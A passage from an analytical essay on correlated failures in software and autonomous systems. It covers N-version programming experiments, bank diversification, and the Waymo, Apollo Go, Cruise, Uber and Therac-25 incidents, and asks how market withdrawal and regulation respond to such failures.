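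Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles. That is correct in exact arithmetic, but at limited precision two slightly different angles can have cosines that look equal. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Students at both universities made the same mistakes even though the programmers had been kept separate. The group's most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other programs.

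Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places. They did not think the specification was to blame, because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities. They cautioned that their result came from only one problem and from programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and said that using several versions might still be worthwhile, though less so than the theory predicted. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

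Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. If these programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million cases. There were 429. The most common mistake was again geometrical. Many programs drew the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle. Switching to another model or language often made no difference. Among pairs of programs from different models that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

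Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The gain came mostly from outvoting the few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group failed 419 times. At the 95th percentile of failures, voting made little difference, with 429 failures for a single program and 419 for a group. At least two of the three programs in those groups shared the fault, so the majority was wrong. As in the beta-factor model, extra copies removed the failures peculiar to one program but left the shared ones.

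This suggests that rival companies' robotaxis will fail together more often than one would expect of separately developed systems, particularly in situations that are hard for any software. The pattern may not be noticeable on an ordinary day, because cars on different streets face different situations. It would become noticeable if something unusual happened across a whole city and every company's software had to deal with it at once.

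### The regulator's dilemma

The programmers in these experiments unintentionally made the same mistakes. Firms can also become alike because each is sensibly reducing its own risk. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) analyse this for banks in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. In their model, each bank divides its money among several assets, each of which may lose value at random, and a bank fails if its total loss is more than it can absorb. The banks don't lend to one another, so one bank's failure doesn't cause another's. The cost to society grows faster than the number of banks that fail.

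Suppose two banks have $100 each, and each fails if it loses more than $20. Every asset has a 90 per cent chance of holding its value, a 9 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of losing 60 per cent, independently of the other assets.

Suppose first that there are two assets and each bank puts all its money into a different one. Any loss then makes a bank fail, so each bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1 per cent.

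If each bank instead splits its money equally between the two assets, it loses only $15 when one asset drops by 30 per cent, and it survives. It has a 2.8 per cent chance of failing, which happens only if an asset loses 60 per cent or both lose 30 per cent. Either bank would choose to split its money, whatever the other did. But the two banks then hold the same assets, so whenever one fails the other does too, and the chance that both fail rises from 1 to 2.8 per cent.

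This is still usually worthwhile, because failures in total have become much rarer. With these numbers, society loses only if two banks failing together is more than ten times as bad as one failing alone. The dilemma is sharper when there are more assets to choose from. With four assets, the banks could each split their money between a different two. Each would again have a 2.8 per cent chance of failing, but they would fail together less than 0.1 per cent of the time. However, each bank could cut its own risk to 1.3 per cent by spreading its money over all four assets, so neither would want to stay with two. If both spread their money this way, they would be identical again and fail together 1.3 per cent of the time, about 16 times as often as when they held different assets.

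Beale and colleagues found that the expected cost to society depends largely on how much risk the banks are exposed to and how much their holdings differ. They suggest that a regulator could make the system more stable, without requiring as much extra capital, by encouraging banks to diversify differently from one another.

### What carries over to fleets

The conflict between private and public safety does carry over. A hospital that buys the surgical robot with the best record makes a good decision for its own patients, but if every hospital buys it, a single fault can stop that type of surgery nationwide. The same goes for robotaxi companies that each pick the most reliable map supplier. An inspector who visited them one at a time would approve every choice, because none of them has made a mistake.

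Fleet operators benefit from similarity for a different reason than banks do. A bank that spreads its money gains because losses on one asset rarely coincide with losses on another, whereas a fleet operator that runs one version can put all its testing into that version, and every mile that any car drives is a chance to find its faults. Splitting the fleet loses some of this testing and experience. Suppose that all failures are shared within a version and the operator divides its 1,000 cars between two independent versions, each as reliable as the original. Expected squared harm halves, from 1,000 to about 500. If the split makes each version fail twice as often, the benefit is gone, and twice as many cars fail on average. Knight and Leveson's results suggest that even assuming the two versions are independent is optimistic.

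Ownership is another difference, because each bank in the model ignores its effect on the others, while a single operator owns the whole fleet. The operator loses a day's fares when every vehicle stops, so it has some reason to prevent that. But it doesn't bear the harm from delayed ambulances, so it will probably still accept more correlation than the city would. This doesn't settle whether rules should require diversity, and the cost of maintaining two versions is an argument against it.

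### Finding a fault once and repairing it everywhere

A good objection to this argument is that if every car has the same fault, one engineer can find it once and repair it in every car overnight. No one can do that with human drivers, who make the same mistakes in every generation. On this view, the uniformity that makes a fleet dangerous also makes it easier to improve, and over the years the improvement should outweigh the danger.

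The objection is strong for faults that cars run into separately. In the version where a bug gives each of the 1,000 cars a 1 in 100 chance of failing each day, about ten cars fail per day. If the operator notices on the first day and has a repair out by the end of the second, there are about 20 failures, compared with 3,650 over a year if nobody acts. The harm depends on how long the fault goes unnoticed and on whether the repair works. Some surgical errors go unnoticed until the pathology results arrive, and Waymo's repairs repeatedly failed to stop its cars passing school buses.

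A repair changes every car at once, so it can introduce a shared fault as well as remove one. The usual precaution is to install the update on a few cars first. How well this works depends on the number of cars and the length of the trial. If an update contains the bug just described, a trial on ten cars for ten days has a 37 per cent chance of passing without a failure. With 100 cars over the same period, that chance drops to about 1 in 23,000.

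The objection is much weaker when the trigger is shared, because the first failure and the thousandth happen at the same time, and the repair can prevent only the next such event. Trials do not help much either. If an event that stops the fleet happens once in 27 years, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will happen during a ten-day trial, however many cars take part. Engineers can predict and simulate some of these events, but they will discover the remaining faults only when the fleet stops.

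## Robotaxi fleets that stopped at once: San Francisco 2025 and Wuhan 2026

Many of Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and at least 100 of Baidu's stalled in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. In both cities the harm came mostly from stopped cars rather than crashes, so the two events are good test cases for distinguishing local failures from systemic ones.

### The San Francisco blackout

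A fire at a substation run by the local electricity company, PG&E, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. If a car cannot determine whether to go, it sends a request to remote staff and waits for confirmation. The staff send advice, but the car still drives itself, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

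Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission, which authorises robotaxi services. It said its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to staff rose far above normal. Staff fell behind, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5.55 pm. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. Service resumed the next day in most of the city.

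Experts who spoke to Axios that week suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from remote staff. By Waymo's account, the requests arrived but there were too few staff to answer them. NDTV's *Are Driverless Taxis Really The Future?* (2025) reports that California's two robotaxi regulators said they were looking into the matter, but neither seems to have published a finding by late November 2026.

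### Cars or stops

Waymo's robotaxis made 1,593 stops in the blackout area between noon and 11 pm that day. The regulator counts a stop when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. The company had only about 1,000 cars in the city. During those hours, 829 cars operated in the area at some point, an average of nearly two stops per car. Waymo has not said how many different cars stopped.

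Waymo pointed out that the count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers' erratic behaviour. But it omits stops shorter than two minutes, and a 90-second stop at a dark junction can still hold up a lot of traffic. In more than 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, although some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

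### What happened to the emergency services

According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), city agencies found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven cases, stalled Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes.

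Fire department records show three cases of Waymo cars obstructing emergency crews. Firefighters on their way to the burning substation found a Waymo car in the road and had to move it to make room for other crews. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 pm encountered a stalled car and arrived 40 minutes late. A third car fully blocked a street near another fire, and a dispatcher who had called Waymo for help was still on hold ten minutes later. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening and spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of it on hold.

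How much of the disruption Waymo caused is unclear. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, 58 per cent more than usual, mostly for problems such as stuck lifts and building alarms. SFMTA concedes that the city cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout, but argues that its records understate the problem because staff were too busy to write reports. The city wanted stricter rules and Waymo did not, so both had an interest in the count.

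The backlog in Waymo's account also cannot explain every stall, because the firefighters met the first car at about 2.20 pm, well before the surge in requests. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers, though empty cars returning to a depot would still have had to get past the dark signals.

### How a queue can stop half a fleet

Stopping to check with a person is sensible when one car meets a broken traffic signal, because someone usually answers promptly and the check might prevent a collision. The same rule becomes harmful when hundreds of cars follow it on the same evening. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman attributed the problem to how Waymo managed the surge of requests.

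A simple calculation shows how suddenly this can happen. Its figures are invented because Waymo has not disclosed how many requests it received or how long it took to answer them. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, complained to the regulator about this lack of disclosure.

Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and its remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, a moving car sends a request every 100 minutes, so eight arrive each minute and hardly any car waits. If a few traffic signals lose power and the interval falls to 50 minutes, 16 requests arrive each minute and the staff still keep up. If a large blackout cuts the interval to 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive each minute at first, twice what the staff can handle, and a queue builds. The queue stops growing once 400 cars are stopped, because the 400 still moving send only 20 requests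 a minute. Each stopped car then waits about 20 minutes for an answer.

In general, with N cars, staff who answer c requests a minute and T minutes between a moving car's requests, the number of cars standing still settles at about:

N − cT

If cT is larger than N, the staff keep up and almost no cars wait. Doubling the staff in this example would clear the queue, but the company would pay for people it rarely needs. Doubling both the fleet and the staff would still leave half the cars stopped, but the city would have 800 cars in its streets instead of 400.

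The San Francisco stoppage began as a common-cause failure, with a shared trigger, and then became a cascade. Each request lengthened the wait for every other car, and the stalled cars added to the congestion that made more cars stop.

Waymo's fix mostly acts on T. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and a company manager told city supervisors that cars there would not need to contact remote staff at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo also set up an alert for sudden rises in requests. These changes will probably be enough for the next blackout. They may also reduce safety, because if confirmation from staff ever prevented a crash, cars that skip it lose some of that protection. Waymo's main evidence that the cars can manage is that they successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but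 it has not said how many of those crossings involved confirmation from staff.

### Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8.57 pm, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, and local media said some passengers spent nearly two hours inside, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The doors opened, but some people did not want to step out into heavy traffic. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that some of the cars had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads. Police said nobody was injured.

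Help was as hard to reach as it had been in San Francisco. One passenger said that the car's emergency button kept cutting him off and that he called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. His account appears in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The next day, police called it a "system failure", which doesn't identify what failed. 凤凰网科技 refers to a failure of the cloud system, the remote computers that the cars connect to, but cites no official finding. In late July neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed any details, according to *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. If the cloud explanation is right, Wuhan was a purer common-cause failure than San Francisco, because a single fault stopped every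 car without requests having to queue. But a surge of requests could also look like a system failure from the street.

### China's suspension of new licences

Apollo Go suspended its Wuhan service on 1 April. Later that month the authorities stopped issuing robotaxi licences nationwide, so companies could not add cars, start trials or enter new cities. Three government bodies, including the industry ministry, told officials from cities with robotaxis to carry out a full safety review, according to EFE's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026).

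The suspension has at least partly ended. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that the review finished in late June and that some cities were issuing permits again by 23 July. EFE's report relies on Bloomberg's account, but some independent evidence supports it. Momenta, a Chinese company, announced that it had received a licence, and Wuhan residents had been filming Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers inside. By 3 August passengers could book rides in three of the city's districts.

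### Floods and freeways

Waymo paused its San Francisco service at about 11 am on 18 November 2026 after several of its cars had blocked junctions on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The earlier fix for blackouts did not help because flooding caused this failure.

Six months earlier, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Stopping short of floodwater protects a car's passenger but may block the junction. It isn't clear whether the software update after the recall made the cars more hesitant. If it did, Waymo reduced the local risk to each passenger but increased the collective risk of many cars stopping at once.

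A week before the flood, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and similar incidents had occurred in May. In *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Kelety (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", while Waymo said that its recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The department restricted the whole fleet over behaviour it saw as recurring, although the cars had kept moving and this was not a mass stoppage.

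### Counting a blocked street as a safety loss

The delayed ambulance and the stranded passengers in Wuhan would both count as safety losses under the broad definitions that Koopman and Widen proposed in 2024, which include "negative societal externalities" among the possible losses. Neither would count if safety meant only the absence of injuries. The definitions apply regardless of blame, so a stalled car is still a loss when the electricity company caused the blackout. They also cover patterns of losses, so 100 stalled cars can be more than 100 times as serious as one.

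Koopman and Widen also redefine safety. A company would have to show that its cars satisfy a set of constraints, some of which would come from people outside the company, instead of reducing risk to an acceptable level in a specified environment. The cars would need an acceptable response to blackouts even if the company never meant them to operate in those conditions.

They accept that engineers cannot analyse everything that might happen in a city, and suggest simple rules. For example, a robotaxi should leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, and should avoid a road where an earlier robotaxi has got stuck. The second rule might have helped in San Francisco, where a photograph that the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance submitted shows at least ten Waymo cars lined up on one street.

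One could object that this makes almost any nuisance a safety matter, including a badly parked delivery van. Koopman and Widen answer that some losses can have very low severity. That seems right, but their definitions don't settle the hardest decision, which is how many minutes of blocked traffic to accept to avoid one collision. A car that stops less often at dark junctions may crash more often. A company using their definitions would still have to state this trade-off, which it could ignore if it only counted injuries.

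The blackout was foreseeable. More than a year earlier, Koopman and Widen had asked what robotaxis would do if a disaster cut power to traffic signals. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Axios afterwards that "California loses power all the time."

California has taken steps to count these losses. The Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) noted in its decision on data reporting that robotaxi companies did not have to give it detailed information about stops without a collision. It then adopted rules that created the two-minute definition Waymo used. But Waymo treats its regular reports on stops as confidential, so the city can't see where the cars stopped or for how long, information it would need to plan for the next emergency.

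### How many stopped cars would gridlock Manhattan

Neither city came to a complete standstill. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many stopped cars would cause one in Manhattan. The paper is about hacking, but its model starts with cars that have already stopped, so it applies equally well to a software fault.

They first simulated traffic on a three-lane road, disabled some of the cars at random and let the others steer around them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85 per cent of the simulations, because stopped cars happened to line up across all the lanes with gaps too small for another car to weave through.

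For a two-lane road with n stopped cars in each lane, their formula for the chance of a complete blockage becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(n²)

Here q is the chance that a given stopped car in the left lane is within 14 metres, along the road, of a given stopped car in the right lane. There are n² such pairs, and any pair that close together can block the road. On a single-lane street, one stopped car is enough. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, q is about 2.8 per cent. Three stopped cars per lane then give a 22 per cent chance of a blockage, six give 64 per cent and twelve give 98 per cent. While blockages are rare, their probability grows roughly with the square of n, which gives some physical basis for the squared harm assumed in the earlier fleet calculations.

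Vivek and colleagues then applied the general formula to every street in Manhattan. Disruptive jams begin at about five stopped cars per kilometre of lane. Up to about ten, only small areas are cut off, and nearly every hospital and fire station can still be reached from anywhere. At about 13, the street network breaks into separate pieces, and access to emergency services falls sharply. Above 20, almost every road is blocked. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars on the whole island, more than 95 per cent of road links stay open, but local damage can still be severe. In one simulation, 2,500 cars blocked over 70 per cent of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

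These thresholds are rough. The model assumes that the cars all stop at once, at random places, and stay there. Most of the stopped cars in San Francisco eventually drove on, so the model overstates the disruption from a blackout of this kind. It also closes only stretches of road, although many of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions. It leaves out the queues that build up behind a blocked road, which understates the disruption. Vivek's later paper, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), simulates jams that spread outwards from the blocked vehicles.

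What happened in San Francisco was closer to the local disruption in the simulations than to the citywide collapse. The 829 cars there, only some of which were stationary at any moment, were well short of 2,500, although San Francisco and Manhattan are different cities. SFMTA argues that systemic risk rises with the number of vehicles and that emergency planning should scale with it. The model supports this and suggests that the risk rises faster than fleet size.

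### Whether the two failures were systemic

The table applies the four criteria of Hacker and colleagues, along with the test from finance of whether people lost a service they need.

| Criterion | San Francisco | Wuhan |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a large part of a system | Yes for the fleet, no for emergency services | Probably for the fleet |
| Harm beyond the sum of individual harms | Yes | Partly |
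| Hard for the system to reverse | No | No |
| Spreads through interacting parts | Yes | Unknown |
| People lose a service they need | Some did, for minutes or hours | Little evidence beyond the robotaxi service |

San Francisco's failure was the more clearly systemic of the two because it spread from the power grid to the traffic signals, the cars, the remote staff and finally the ambulance and fire crews, and it harmed people who had never ordered a robotaxi. But its effects were fairly mild. The emergency services kept working, with three recorded cases among 801 fire department calls, and the impairment was limited even if the true number was several times higher. A larger fleet or an earthquake could have made the event much worse by using up the city's remaining spare capacity.

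The Wuhan stoppage was systemic for Apollo Go, whose customers in the city lost the service for months. It was less clearly systemic for Wuhan itself. The cars disrupted traffic and prompted many calls to the police, but there are no reports of delayed ambulances. No cause has been published, so it is also impossible to tell whether the failure spread from car to car or hit each one separately.

The suspension of licences affected more companies than the stoppage did. Companies whose cars had not failed could not expand anywhere in China for about three months, because regulators did not yet know whether those cars had the same weakness. Sound banks are affected in the same way when a shock hits many banks at once.

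## How market withdrawal corrects a local failure

China's licence freeze also held back companies whose cars had never failed. Withdrawal is easier to aim when one product injures one person. The maker or a regulator takes that product out of use, its competitors carry on, and few people get hurt in the meantime. This argument depends on six premises:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone traces it to the product.
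3. Buyers, the maker or a regulator respond.
4. Whoever responds can stop the units already in use, as well as new sales.
5. Little further harm occurs before the units stop.
6. Users have an acceptable alternative.

If any of the first five is false, people keep getting hurt. If there is no alternative, the withdrawal itself does harm, for example to patients who need an operation that only the suspended robot can perform.

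### Why a dangerous product loses money

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, use the economics of product safety to explain why a company might act without a regulator's order. Buyers who know a product is dangerous refuse it or pay less. Selling such a product also damages the company's reputation, which matters more the longer the company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators. Lawsuits and stricter rules may follow.

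Suppose a robot lawnmower costs $1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance, over its working life, of causing an injury that costs $500,000. The expected cost of injury is $500, so the mower's full cost is $1,500. A rival with a better blade guard costs $1,200 and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same injury, so its full cost is $1,250. Buyers who know only the prices pick the cheaper, more dangerous mower, but if they also know the injury figures, they pick the safer one, and the first maker has to fit a better guard or lose sales.

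Informing buyers isn't enough if other people get hurt. If three-quarters of the injuries happen to neighbours, a well-informed but selfish buyer counts only a quarter of the injury costs. To that buyer, the dangerous mower costs $1,125 and the safer one about $1,213, so the buyer again chooses the dangerous one. Lawsuits can correct this. If courts make manufacturers pay for every injury, the price of the dangerous mower has to rise to about $1,500 and the price of the safer one to about $1,250, and even a buyer who knows nothing about mowers will choose the safer one.

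Askell and colleagues doubt that buyers of AI systems will know enough for market withdrawal to work well. Passengers can't evaluate aviation software, and machine learning is still harder to evaluate because even its developers struggle to explain its decisions. An overconfident company may not know about the danger either. Buyers could wait to see which products fail, but then somebody has to suffer the early failures. That may be tolerable when each failure injures one person, but Askell and colleagues are more worried about catastrophic or irreversible failures.

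Competition lets buyers switch from an unsafe product to a competitor's, but a company racing to be first may cut its safety work, and its rivals may then cut theirs to keep up. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also profit from being early, don't race in this way. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together set a minimum standard in older industries. They also concede that being first may be worth less than companies think, in which case companies have less reason to race.

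Evidence on whether recalls hurt a maker's reputation is mixed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman reported in 1985 that recalls cost the shareholders of drug and car companies more than the direct expense of the recall. George Hoffer and two colleagues re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little sign of such a loss. Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild found in 2006 that carmakers with good reputations lost more market share after a recall than those with poor ones.

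### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a woman about 20 feet after a collision. After any collision, Cruise's software chose between pulling over and staying put, partly according to where the impact was. It wrongly classified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her with it. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 copies of the driverless software, dating back to October 2021, and states that all of them had the defect. The defect could easily go unnoticed because it mattered only after an unusual collision, such as one with a person lying low in the car's path.

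Cruise noticed the dragging within hours. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired, found that more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October (Cruise, 2024). Cruise planned to play a video of the crash and let the "video speak for itself", so nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly. Journalists saw a version that ended just before the taxi hit the woman.

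Quinn Emanuel attributed much of this to the leadership's fixation on correcting news reports that blamed the taxi, rather than the human driver, for the first collision. The lawyers concluded that Cruise had meant to disclose the dragging, and employees said that police, firefighters and the city's transport agency had seen and discussed the full video. But the lawyers interviewed none of those officials. The company's written report is harder to excuse, because federal rules required a description of what happened after the crash and Cruise left out the dragging. It gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the account, even in a second report ten days after the crash.

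Cruise later admitted to a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution for three years if it complied with their terms. In a separate settlement over incomplete crash reports, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. The agency had discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company.

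California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Cruise that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended the company's permits to run driverless cars. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists among the reasons that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver on board.

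Cruise had spent those three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations to find out whether the error could recur, and it finished the day before the suspension. On 26 October it estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and it paused its whole driverless fleet. It issued the recall in early November. Cruise and General Motors owned all the cars, so there were no outside owners to notify. Cruise installed the corrected software in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in the driverless ones before they returned to the road.

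Those figures give a rough estimate of the risk from the delay. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, they would have covered about 2.1 million miles in 22 days. By Cruise's estimate, the chance of at least one more such collision over that distance was between 2 and 19 per cent. The expected number of further injuries was well below one, though three weeks is a long time to leave a known danger on the road. The premise that little harm occurs before a product is withdrawn held here because the fault was rare and the fleet was small.

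### Did the market or the regulator stop Cruise?

Passengers did not force Cruise off the road. They had no way of knowing about the dragging while the company left it out of its public account. The danger was also to pedestrians, so a passenger who cared only about a cheap and comfortable ride had no reason to leave. Those who did want to leave could switch to Waymo, which NBC Bay Area reported was still running driverless cars in California.

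The DMV ended Cruise's driverless service in California. Its order did not apply elsewhere, so Cruise itself chose the wider pause. Its stated reasons included the DMV's action and a wish to improve trust in the communities where it operated. Cruise might have paused anyway, as it had just finished its review, but by then it had known the essential facts for three weeks and had kept its cars running.

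Investors acted much later, in December 2024, when GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis (GM, 2024). GM cited increasing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business, and did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had lost over $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled* (2024). Losing its permits presumably hurt Cruise, but a company losing money at that rate might well have closed without any accident. The two federal penalties came to $2 million, about one five-thousandth of those losses, so they can hardly have mattered.

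Regulators had also missed earlier chances to act. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, describes a Cruise car that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, which was physically impossible at that car's speed. The two cars collided, injuring passengers in both. The bus collision followed in March 2023. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco had asked the state's utilities commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before letting them expand. On the day of the suspension, the city was still asking the commission to reverse what it called an unlimited expansion.

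Withdrawal can also leave a safety question unanswered. NHTSA had opened an investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. The *ODI Resume* (2025) records 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five ended in collisions, three of them with injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because Cruise had issued its recall and gone out of business. It never ruled on whether the cars were cautious enough in general, and other companies might have learned from such a ruling.

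### When a recall is a software update

Owners of ordinary cars usually have to take them to a dealer for a recall repair, and the US government estimates that a quarter to a third of recalled cars never get one. A robotaxi company can repair its whole fleet without relying on individual owners to bring cars in. After the bus collision, Cruise updated every affected car by 25 March 2023, more than a week before it filed the recall, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists no further collisions from that fault.

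A repair can reach every car and still not work, as Waymo found with the school buses, so installing it on the whole fleet is weak evidence that the problem is fixed. Stronger evidence is that the behaviour stops, but this takes a long time to establish when the behaviour is rare. If the Cruise error recurs only once in 10 million to 100 million miles, a repaired fleet could drive for months without an incident even if the repair had done nothing. Cruise could at least replay the crash in simulation, and it reported that with the new software the car would have stayed where it was.

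An installation count also leaves out side effects. If the update after Waymo's recall over flooded roads made its cars more hesitant, the recall figures would still show a complete success.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 was a test vehicle, so it had no buyers who could stop buying it. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, reconstructs the crash from 48 official, company and press reports. The car's sensors detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it could no longer use her earlier movements to predict her path.

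The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action, to reduce false alarms, and had relied on the human operator to brake. The software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before the impact. She had repeatedly looked down, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show.

The failure had organisational causes too. Five months earlier Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no dedicated safety manager for the tests and no automated way of checking that operators were paying attention. Employees who saw a safety problem had no authority to halt the testing, so the premise that somebody responds had failed inside the company before anyone died.

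California had revoked Uber's licences for flouting the state's rules, but this only moved the cars to Arizona, which Uber chose partly because it regulated lightly. Uber stopped its road tests after Herzberg's death, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test about a week later.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, by Marchant and Bazzi, reports that Herzberg's relatives sued and Uber quickly settled on undisclosed terms. A settlement like this can compensate a family, but buyers and other companies learn nothing from it. The detailed public account of the crash came largely from a federal investigation.

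Lawsuits can also make a manufacturer pay for an accident its product did not cause. Marchant and Bazzi describe a motorcyclist who ran into a Cruise car in 2017. The police blamed only him, but he sued General Motors, which settled on terms his lawyer called satisfactory. Driverless cars can in principle avoid more collisions than people can, so after almost any crash a lawyer can argue that the car should have avoided it. Marchant and Bazzi fear that such claims will keep cars that are safer than human drivers off the road. One settlement is weak evidence for this, and the fear of lawsuits also gives manufacturers a reason to find faults early. Still, the amount a manufacturer pays over lawsuits may not match how dangerous its product is.

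### Medical harm is harder to notice

A radiation overdose is harder to notice than a car crash, which has witnesses. The overdose may look like an ordinary treatment, and because the patient was usually already ill, doctors can mistake the harm for the disease or a known side effect.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in 1993. After the first accident, the hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer whether the machine could have caused the injury, and the company said it could not. After the second, the company blamed a faulty switch, though it had never been able to reproduce the failure, and claimed that its modification had made the machine vastly safer.

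In March 1986 a hospital in Texas stopped using its machine after an overdose. Engineers could not reproduce the fault, so the hospital resumed treatment, and a second patient received an overdose within days. The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the error appeared when the operator edited the treatment settings quickly. The company corrected that error, but a different one injured another patient the following January. Regulators then had hospitals stop using the machines routinely until the company made broader changes.

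Stopping the product would have been easy, because only 11 of these machines existed and anyone could have switched them off. The difficulty was proving that the machine was at fault, which took months and several more injuries. The maker's confidence in its product slowed this down, which fits Askell and colleagues' worry about overconfident companies.

Public attention to a danger can improve products quickly. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. It had reconfigured the scanner a year earlier. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the manufacturers involved in this and similar accidents had broken no rules, and courts cleared them of liability because the errors were mainly the hospitals'.

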